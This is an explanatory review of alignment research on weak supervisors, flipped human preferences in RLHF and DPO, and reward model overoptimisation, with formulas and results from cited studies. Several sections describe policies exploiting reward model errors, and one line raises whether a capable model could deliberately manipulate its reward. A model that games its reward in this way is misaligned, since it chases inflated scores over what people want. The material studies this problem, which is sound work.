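Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. This makes the training target a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer. For the largest students, the weight on the student's answer rose to 75 per cent during training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20 per cent but the student favours "yes", the student's answer counts as 100 per cent, and the target at that weight is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 100, or 80 per cent. Training then pushes the student towards "yes" even though the supervisor's label favours "no".

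With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. For smaller students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training. Like early-learning regularisation, it can also reinforce the student's own mistakes. It didn't help much when the question included the supervisor's answer, and the average share recovered was then about 5 per cent.

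The research group EleutherAI later used smaller models, a supervisor with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, and noted that the extra term did not seem to have a large effect at those sizes. This fits the original results, where most of the term's benefit appeared when the gap between the two models was much larger.

In chess, a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling puzzles for the next, worked better than having the smallest model label them directly for the largest. The chain brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered. None of the methods worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

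### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Developers with a fixed budget can buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones. If the errors are random and there are two possible answers, the earlier scaling rule estimates roughly how many quick labels replace one correct label: about 2.8 at 80 per cent accuracy and about 25 at 60 per cent. If a careful label costs ten times as much as a quick one, quick labels are therefore the better buy at 80 per cent accuracy and careful ones at 60 per cent.

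More data doesn't make up for systematic errors the way it can for random ones. Additional labels from a weak supervisor help the student learn the task at first, but they also help it learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits these labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels.

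Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels in which the weak supervisor was most confident, the top 5 to 20 per cent for each class. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60 per cent accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80 per cent, presumably because removing mistakes no longer made up for losing so much data.

A small set of correct labels can systematically leave out hard cases, because people label easy cases most reliably. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correctly labelled easy puzzles. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models without the extra training, and sometimes slightly worse.

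In one test on the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels, using the internal state of an untuned model, was right 72 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers trained the model on weak labels before fitting the classifier on true ones, accuracy rose to 78 per cent. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82 per cent. Training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model's internal state, even though the model's own answers were still noticeably worse than the classifier's. Because a linear classifier has far fewer weights to fit than the whole model, the second stage might need relatively few true labels.

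*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes choosing among weak labels by learning when to trust the supervisor. It reports that earlier work had left a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true ones. It also warns that a supervisor's errors can grow dramatically on data unlike its training data, and that confident but wrong labels can then disrupt the student's learning entirely. Filtering labels by the supervisor's confidence would not remove these errors.

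## How many wrong human preferences can reward training absorb?

People who compare chatbot answers make mistakes too, and RLHF learns from their choices. If the mistakes are random, a reward model can usually still score the better of two answers higher when 30 per cent of its training comparisons are reversed. But its scores for good and bad answers are closer together, which weakens the training signal for the policy.

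### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the margin m, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

This is the logistic function. Raters choose A half the time at a margin of 0, 73 per cent of the time at a margin of 1, and 95 per cent at a margin of 3. Inverting the function gives the margin as the natural logarithm of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)), so if 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting margin is about 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

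### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose that each recorded comparison has a probability e of being a preference flip, and that raters without flips would prefer A with probability p. This is uniform label noise with two classes, so the earlier formula for recorded labels becomes

recorded preference for A = e + (1 − 2e)p

As with labels, the answer that most raters prefer still wins more often as long as e is below 50 per cent.

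The margin is less robust to flipped labels. With a true margin of 1, p is 0.731. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the recorded preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.731 = 0.639, and the fitted margin is the log-odds of that figure, 0.57. The other fitted margins are calculated the same way.

| Flip rate | True margin of 1 | True margin of 3 | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
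| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The last column exists because even an answer that every rater prefers wins only a share 1 − e of the recorded comparisons. Flips therefore compress large differences more than small ones. When 20 per cent of preferences are flipped, a true margin of 10 yields a fitted margin of 1.39, only slightly more than a true margin of 3 yields.

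These figures treat each pair separately, but a reward model must give each answer a single score. Suppose A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2. With 20 per cent of preferences flipped, the best-fitting margin is 0.99 for each of these pairs but only 1.32 for A against C. Scores that fit the first two margins would put A ahead of C by 1.98, so no set of scores fits all three, and training produces a compromise between them.

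### Reward models with added flips

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped preferences in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of the comparisons flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Shen and colleagues conclude that performance hardly changes until 30 to 40 per cent of the data is flipped.

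The models' confidence fell much further. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities they gave to the better answers clustered around 50 per cent, as the formula predicts. With 30 per cent flips, a model that has learned the recorded frequencies should never give an answer a probability above 70 per cent. Some loss of confidence was an improvement, because the models trained without added flips had been overconfident. On one dataset, the average gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

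Reporting accuracy as a percentage of a model's best makes the models look more tolerant than they were, because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. If a model's best accuracy is 70 per cent, keeping 95 per cent of it leaves 66.5 per cent, but keeping 79 per cent leaves only about 55. The lowest figure, 79 per cent, came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The smallest model kept 89 per cent on the same data, so the larger model was not more tolerant in this case.

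### Training on comparisons directly

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It pursues the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. The ideal policy for a reward r is then

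π(A) = π_ref(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z

where π(A) is the policy's probability of writing answer A, π_ref(A) is the reference model's, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the same request. That term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's:

m = β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

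DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy to make the recorded preferences probable. The policy therefore contains its own reward model, whose margins measure how much training has raised the probability of one answer relative to another.

The size of the margins therefore matters, because training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(m/β), where m is the margin. With β at 0.5, a true margin of 3 multiplies the odds by about 400. Flipping 20 per cent of the preferences reduces that factor to 11, and flipping 40 per cent reduces it to 2. The ideal policy still favours the right answer with either level of flips, but it moves much less from its starting point.

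### Does 10 per cent more noise cost 30 points?

In the abstract of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler report that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can reduce the win rate by 30 points. This figure is often repeated, and it suggests that this kind of training is fragile.

The researchers trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and another to answer chat requests. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt, which were paired at random. A reward model with 11 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair, and its choices counted as correct. The researchers then corrupted some of these choices, trained each small model on the corrupted data with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones.

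The win rate fell steeply only at noise rates above 40 per cent, where 10 more points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Below 30 per cent, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points. At 45 per cent noise, the trained models still beat their earlier versions more than half the time, and at 50 per cent they did slightly worse than those versions.

The formula for flips explains most of this pattern. As the flip rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the factor 1 − 2e falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6. Between 40 and 50 per cent, it falls from 0.2 to zero. By the earlier scaling rule, matching clean data takes about 6 times as many comparisons at 30 per cent flips, and far more above 40, but Gao and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed. Shen and colleagues' main result is for 30 per cent flips, where Gao and colleagues also found moderate losses, so the two studies conflict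 much less than their summaries suggest.

The choice of measure may explain some of the remaining difference. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while a win rate also depends on how far the policy has moved towards better answers, and smaller margins move it less. This would also fit another finding by Gao and colleagues, that raising β to protect the policy from noise generally did not help and sometimes did harm. A higher β further limits how far the policy moves, when flipped preferences have already reduced that movement. They used only DPO, so their experiment cannot show whether a separate reward model would have tolerated the noise better.

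Tolerance also depends on how easily the model can distinguish the answers. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed a simplified setting in which a model represents two kinds of example as two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model's error stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50 per cent. If they are loose, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), where e is the flip rate and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Halving γ increases this bound about as much as raising the flip rate from zero to 25 per cent.

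They tested this on statements that express particular attitudes, using DPO and two related methods. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model separated statements for and against "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between agents who cannot communicate) more than three times as widely as those about a "desire to remove safety precautions". Its accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the first topic but soon began to fall almost linearly on the second. A 3-billion-parameter model separated both topics less well and tolerated fewer flips. Each answer in the theoretical analysis is a single token, which makes the task close to binary classification, so the result may carry over only loosely to comparisons between long answers.

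Differences in the noise range explain most of the apparent conflict, and some evidence suggests that the measure and the separation of the answers also contribute. Nobody has yet varied the measure, the method and the data one at a time in a single experiment.

### Correcting the loss for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can change the loss so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives such a correction.

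Let L be the ordinary DPO loss when the data show the true order of two answers, and L′ the loss when they show the reverse. With flips, the average loss is (1 − e)L + eL′, where it should be L. To repair this, we can give the loss for the recorded order a weight x, add the loss for the opposite order with a weight y, and choose the weights so that the average comes out as L. That requires

(1 − e)x + ey = 1

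ex + (1 − e)y = 0

The first equation keeps L at its full weight, and the second removes L′. The solution is x = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and y = −e/(1 − 2e). At a flip rate of 20 per cent, training multiplies the loss for the recorded order by 4/3 and subtracts 1/3 of the loss for the opposite order.

The correction removes the bias, but wrong preferences still increase the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified type of policy and a reference model that produces sufficiently varied answers, the policy's error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. To keep that bound constant, n has to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as before.

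The method also requires a value for e, and assumes that it is the same for every comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues choose the value by cross-validation, testing several on data held back from training. Overestimating e can do harm. If the real flip rate is 20 per cent and a developer assumes 30, the average loss becomes 1.25L − 0.25L′. This has no minimum, because L′ keeps growing as the margin widens, so training keeps pushing the margin wider. Even with the right value of e, the loss for any single recorded comparison has the same form and so has no minimum either. The cancellation works on average over many similar comparisons, and can fail if a policy memorises individual ones.

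Conservative DPO, an older variant, adds the loss for the opposite order, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. At an assumed flip rate of 20 per cent, it treats every recorded preference as 80 per cent certain. This stops margins from growing without limit, but it also shrinks margins that the flipped labels have already shrunk. For an answer that every rater prefers, the fitted margin is 0.75, compared with 1.39 for ordinary DPO.

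Developers can also discard doubtful comparisons. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which their large reward model was confident about the better answer. This did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It helped greatly with two other kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs, even though a confidence threshold of 80 per cent removed over half the data. At a threshold of 99 per cent, too little data remained and performance fell. The test favoured filtering because the filter used the same model that defined the right answers. *Clean First, Align Later* is a later benchmark that compares 13 automated methods for cleaning preference data.

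### Flips that depend on the answers

The rate at which real raters flip comparisons varies, and it may be higher when the answers are long or hard to read. To simulate this, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, computed a flip score for each comparison from features such as the length of the answers and how predictable they were to a language model. They then reversed every comparison whose score exceeded a threshold.

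The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO on two datasets. Accuracy is the share of clean test comparisons in which the policy's margin favoured the better answer. For the win rate, an AI judge compared the policy's answers with those the model gave before DPO.

| Flips | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
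|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, the policy's error rate on new comparisons roughly followed the flip rate. With enough data, random flips at these rates should not change which answer wins more often in any pair. Here, though, the flips made the wrong answer win more often in comparisons with certain features, and the policy seems to have learned to prefer the wrong answer in those comparisons.

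All three kinds of noise that Gao and colleagues tested left the better answer in every pair more likely to win, which is probably why they found that the kind of noise made little difference. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold at the average flip rate even if some comparisons are more likely to be flipped than others. The HH_Golden results suggest that this is true only if the chance of a flip is unrelated to anything the model can detect.

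Accuracy can also be a poor predictor of the quality of a policy's own writing, as measured by win rate. On HH_Golden, flipping 10 per cent of the preferences lowered accuracy by about 5 points and win rate by about 53. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40 per cent reduced accuracy almost to chance but barely changed the win rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO is especially prone to overfitting on HH_Golden because the preferred and rejected answers there come from distinct distributions. If so, a small share of reversed pairs could change a policy's whole style of writing.

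Their own method, flipping-aware DPO, trains a small second model to estimate the flip probability e of each comparison. It then converts the policy's prediction p into e + (1 − 2e)p and compares the result with the recorded choice. If the estimates are right, the policy fits the recorded choices best when it predicts the preferences that raters would have recorded without flips. The policy trains briefly first, so that the second model can use what the policy has learned before the policy starts to fit the flips. Accuracy on HH_Golden stayed above 98 per cent at every flip rate, and the win rate stayed between 79 and 89 per cent.

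The test suited the method because a formula of the same type had generated the flips, although Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting the second model see only features based on length. Real raters' mistakes may depend on things that no one thinks to measure. The method could also "correct" preferences that were right, since a group of comparisons that contradicts the general pattern may reflect a real exception in what people want.

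### Comparing methods with the same flips

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compared six methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, after randomly flipping the preferences in up to 30 per cent of the training pairs. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of its answers to test prompts that an AI safety judge rated unsafe. Before this training, the share was 73.3 per cent.

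| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| IPO | 61.7% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and Dr.DPO optimises under a pessimistic assumption about which comparisons are reliable. After 30 per cent of training, CompassDPO, the researchers' own method, starts blending in the reverse order for a few comparisons that strongly contradict what the policy has learned. It also limits the influence of comparisons with unusually high losses. Like early-learning regularisation for images, it depends on what the policy learns early being right.

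Ordinary DPO's win rate in this experiment fell by only 2.4 points, from 44.2 to 41.8 per cent, but training without added flips had raised it by only 4 points, from the untrained model's 40.2. The safety results show the effect of the flips more clearly. Ordinary DPO reduced unsafe answers by 16 points without added flips but by only 4 with 30 per cent flips, so the flips cancelled about three-quarters of the benefit. Robust DPO kept about half of its benefit, and CompassDPO about 85 per cent.

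Dr.DPO and CompassDPO had most of their lead before any flips were added. The original labels may already contain many errors, or these methods may train the policy more effectively for other reasons. The same ambiguity applies to Robust DPO on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. With no added flips, it left 6.6 per cent of answers unsafe, compared with 26.6 per cent for DPO. Its loss keeps falling as margins widen, so it may just push the policy harder in the direction that most of the labels already favour.

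### How much do real raters disagree?

Experimenters know the noise rate when they flip preference labels themselves, but in real preference data they have to estimate it from disagreement. Gao and colleagues collected estimates from earlier work, in which preferences differed from a reference judgement in 19 to 37 per cent of cases for crowd workers, 15 to 41 per cent for AI judges and 21 to 37 per cent for reward models. Im and Li cite noise estimates of 25 to 30 per cent for HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues cite 73 per cent agreement between annotators on general instructions.

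If two raters make independent errors, they disagree more often than either one is wrong. Two raters who each flip a share e of clear comparisons agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 73 per cent agreement implies that each is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the real error rate may be much higher than their disagreement suggests.

Some disagreement between raters is not error. *RE-PO*, a paper on learning from unreliable raters, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and careless or hostile feedback as sources of noise in preference data. But raters may also disagree because two answers are about equally good, or because one person wants a short answer and another a thorough one. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such disagreement. At a margin of 1, two careful raters would disagree 39 per cent of the time even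 if no labels were flipped.

The reward model can learn how much better one answer is than another only if raters sometimes disagree. If they always chose the same answer, the best-fitting margin would be infinite, whether the improvement was slight or large.

Flips and close calls can produce identical data. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. With no flips, the margin is 0.41. With 20 per cent flips, the same data imply a margin of 0.69, and with 40 per cent flips they imply that everyone really prefers A. A developer who corrects for flips that did not occur will turn a mild preference into a strong one. To tell flips from close calls, she could include comparisons with an obvious right answer and count how often raters get them wrong, though people may make more mistakes on hard comparisons.

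Agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect target. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label two preference datasets. Its labels matched the human ones 74.7 per cent of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8 per cent on a dataset of summaries. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, used its scores to find the comparisons most likely to be mislabelled, and replaced those labels with human ones, which covered 6 to 7 per cent of the data. After several rounds, they used the reward model to relabel the whole dataset and trained policies on the result with DPO.

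| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | Summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

GPT-4o's labels differed from the human labels at similar rates on the two datasets, but replacing the human labels with them lowered the win rate by 6.5 points on HH-RLHF and only 1 point on summaries. The mixed labels gave higher win rates than the human labels on both datasets, although roughly a tenth of them differed from the human ones. The researchers attribute this to their procedure filtering out some of the noise and bias in the human labels. An AI model judged the wins, so the procedure may instead have moved the labels closer to those AI judges would favor.

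## What happens when a policy is optimised against a slightly wrong reward?

If a reward is nearly right in every situation the policy could reach, even perfect optimisation against it does little harm. Developers can rarely be sure of this, because they usually know only how often the reward model is wrong on a sample of answers. Optimisation moves the policy away from that sample, towards answers with inflated scores. The damage depends on how large the rare errors are and whether they tend to occur in poor answers.

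### A reward that is nearly right everywhere

In many reinforcement learning problems, the policy collects rewards over a long series of steps. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by g^t, where g is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The sum of these discounted rewards is called the return. If no reward exceeds 1, the return can't exceed 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). With g at 0.99, the maximum is 100.

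If the reward used in training is wrong by at most e in every state, the policy that is best under this reward has a true return at most 2e/(1 − g) below that of the best possible policy, where g is the discount factor. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) gives this result as a lemma.

1. For any given policy, the two rewards differ by at most e at each step, so the two returns differ by at most e/(1 − g).
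2. The training reward may therefore overrate the policy it favours by up to e/(1 − g), and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount.
3. Under the training reward, the favoured policy does at least as well as the truly best one. Its true return can therefore fall short by at most the sum of the two mistakes, 2e/(1 − g).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, e is 0.01 and g is 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. If g is 0.999, the loss is at most 20 out of a possible 1,000, which is also 2%.

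The bound holds however powerful the optimiser is. It is the best support Simplicia could find for her suggestion that slightly wrong ratings would make a future AI system only slightly worse. But e is the largest error in any state, including states no one has seen, and developers have no general way to measure it.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers can measure the average error on a sample of the policy's behaviour, but a small average error guarantees much less than a small maximum error. Suppose the starting policy spends one step in 10,000 in a state where the true reward is 0 and the training reward is 1. Everywhere else the training reward is exact, and the policy can earn at most 0.9 per step. The average error is 0.0001. If 0.0001 were also the largest error, the policy could lose at most 0.02 of its return.

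But the largest error is 1, and the best policy under the training reward is to go to the faulty state and stay there. If the policy can get there quickly, it scores nearly 100 on the training reward but close to 0 on the true reward, losing about 90 in true return. The bound allows a loss of 200 here, so it gives no protection.

Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible policy's. A reward with low average error can still lead to high regret because optimisation changes how often the policy produces each wrongly scored answer. For example, best-of-n selection keeps the top-scoring of n sampled answers. It makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, because an answer can only be selected if it is among the n draws. The average squared error can therefore grow at most n-fold, and its square root, the typical size of an error, at most √n-fold.

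*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that regret can grow at this rate. In a hard case constructed for the proof, regret is at least about 0.17 × ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. For the same reward model with ε = 0.01, regret is at least about 0.017 with n = 100 draws and 0.17 with n = 10,000.

### Choosing the best of a thousand answers

That is a worst case. With better-behaved errors, best-of-n selection works well. Suppose the true values of a model's answers follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the reward model's errors independently follow the same distribution. Each answer's score is its true value plus the error.

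The highest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24. The scores have twice that variance, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of this score. The chosen answer therefore has a true value of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the scores were exact. A developer with exact scores could do equally well by choosing from fewer than 60 answers.

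Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that when errors are normally distributed, optimisation increases true value and error in proportion to their variances. With such errors, more selection always helps, but a developer who takes the scores at face value will expect too much.

Large errors can reverse this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. One example is Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but produces a value above 10 about once in 200 draws. The table gives the average true value of the chosen answer for each error distribution.

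| Answers to choose from | Exact scores | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the winning answer's true value peaks at around ten draws and then falls back towards zero, the average for a random answer. The developer sees only the winning score, which keeps rising. Among 1,000 answers, the largest error is typically above 20, while the best true value is only about 3, so the answer with the largest error almost always wins, and its true value is that of an ordinary answer.

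### What a limit on drift can prevent

In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the probability that the trained policy gives it, divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the trained policy's answers. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

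The penalty is supposed to keep the policy among answers that the reward model can score reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this works. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence. For example, a policy might behave exactly like the starting model except that one answer in a million scores ten million, which raises the average score by 10. The KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were before training.

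- If a share 1/t² of answers originally scored above t, the starting model wrote such an answer once in 10¹⁴ times. The policy has made these answers a hundred million times likelier, and the logarithm of that is about 18. But they make up only a millionth of its output, so KL is about 0.00002.
- If the share was e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the logarithm is about ten million, and KL is about 10. That is as far as choosing the best of 60,000 answers would move the model.

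A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages extreme scores when the tail is light but barely discourages them when it is heavy. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy's true value hardly changes, because nearly all of its answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" here means only that optimisation achieves nothing of value. Their theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy, because other policies may score equally well and the details of training determine which one it finds.

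A second theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. With such errors, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided that true value has no upper limit. This extends the favourable case in the table to reinforcement learning.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the errors average zero for answers of every quality, but only answers within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a middling answer with a lucky error than from an exceptional answer, so a strict enough threshold selects almost only middling answers. Their average true value tends to 1, not to zero as the paper states, because the threshold still favours the best of the middling answers. Selection still gets stuck at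 mediocre quality, as the paper argues, even though the reward is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed.

To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers scored random text with a small open reward model and a medium-sized one. They used the medium-sized model to score 16,000 chatbot answers as well. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous set was consistent with a light tail. The researchers also searched for text that the medium-sized model scored highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They did not search every possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

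Bounding the reward also prevents the failure that heavy tails cause, but it can introduce a new error. For example, profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and an agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain gain or loss has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Measured curves

In experiments, optimising a policy against a reward model can make the policy worse, which would never happen if the reward model's errors were all light-tailed and independent. Measuring this effect with human raters is expensive, because each point on a curve of true quality requires many new judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels, and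 optimised a language model against each one.

Overoptimisation can occur even when no labels are wrong. The gold model labelled every pair according to its own scores, so the comparisons contained no preference flips. The smaller models were still imperfect because their capacity and data were limited. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

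Two formulas fit the curves. Let d be the square root of KL, and let R be the gain in gold score. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement and β the strength of overoptimisation. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the result for up to 60,000. They calculated the KL in that experiment with the log n formula from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a model to summarise Reddit posts by optimising it against human comparisons.

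Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all sizes while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. For best-of-n, halving β with α unchanged would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not improve the gold score, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially.

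"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. The larger policy started at a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence from the initial policy, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring about capable policies, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward deliberately.

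Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL. It only made training settle at a lower KL, so its effect resembled stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. KL is also a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score.

The errors that make the gold score fall are systematic, in the sense used for labels. Independent normal noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the measured one but never makes it decline. The researchers mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that errors and quality are related, because open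 reward models seem to have light tails. Optimising for high error would then also bring out features that make an answer worse.

New comparisons should help with errors of this kind, because raters can mark down the overlong answers once the policy starts writing them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. Taken literally, the formula would multiply the peak gain by k. The researchers did not test it, and they say it must fail beyond some number of rounds.

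Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting the objective for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

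In all these experiments, the gold model stands in for the raters, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its raters but not how far the raters depart from what people actually want. If raters share a false belief, answers based on it get high gold scores, and the true curve may turn down sooner than the measured one.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

The OpenAI experiments did not produce a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true values of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given request with probability p. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and moved no further than a KL of K can gain at most

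σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K applies to any kind of optimisation. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers with exact scores uses a KL of 5.9, so the limit is √11.8, or 3.4 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 3.2. The part with M is there because a policy can do better than chance only among answers that the comparisons provide some information about. A developer should therefore let K grow about as fast as log M, since slower growth wastes information and faster growth risks overoptimisation.

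Extra data bring quickly diminishing returns. When data are the limiting factor, squaring the relevant number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 answers. These peaks grew linearly with √(log M), and the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of their variation. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well.

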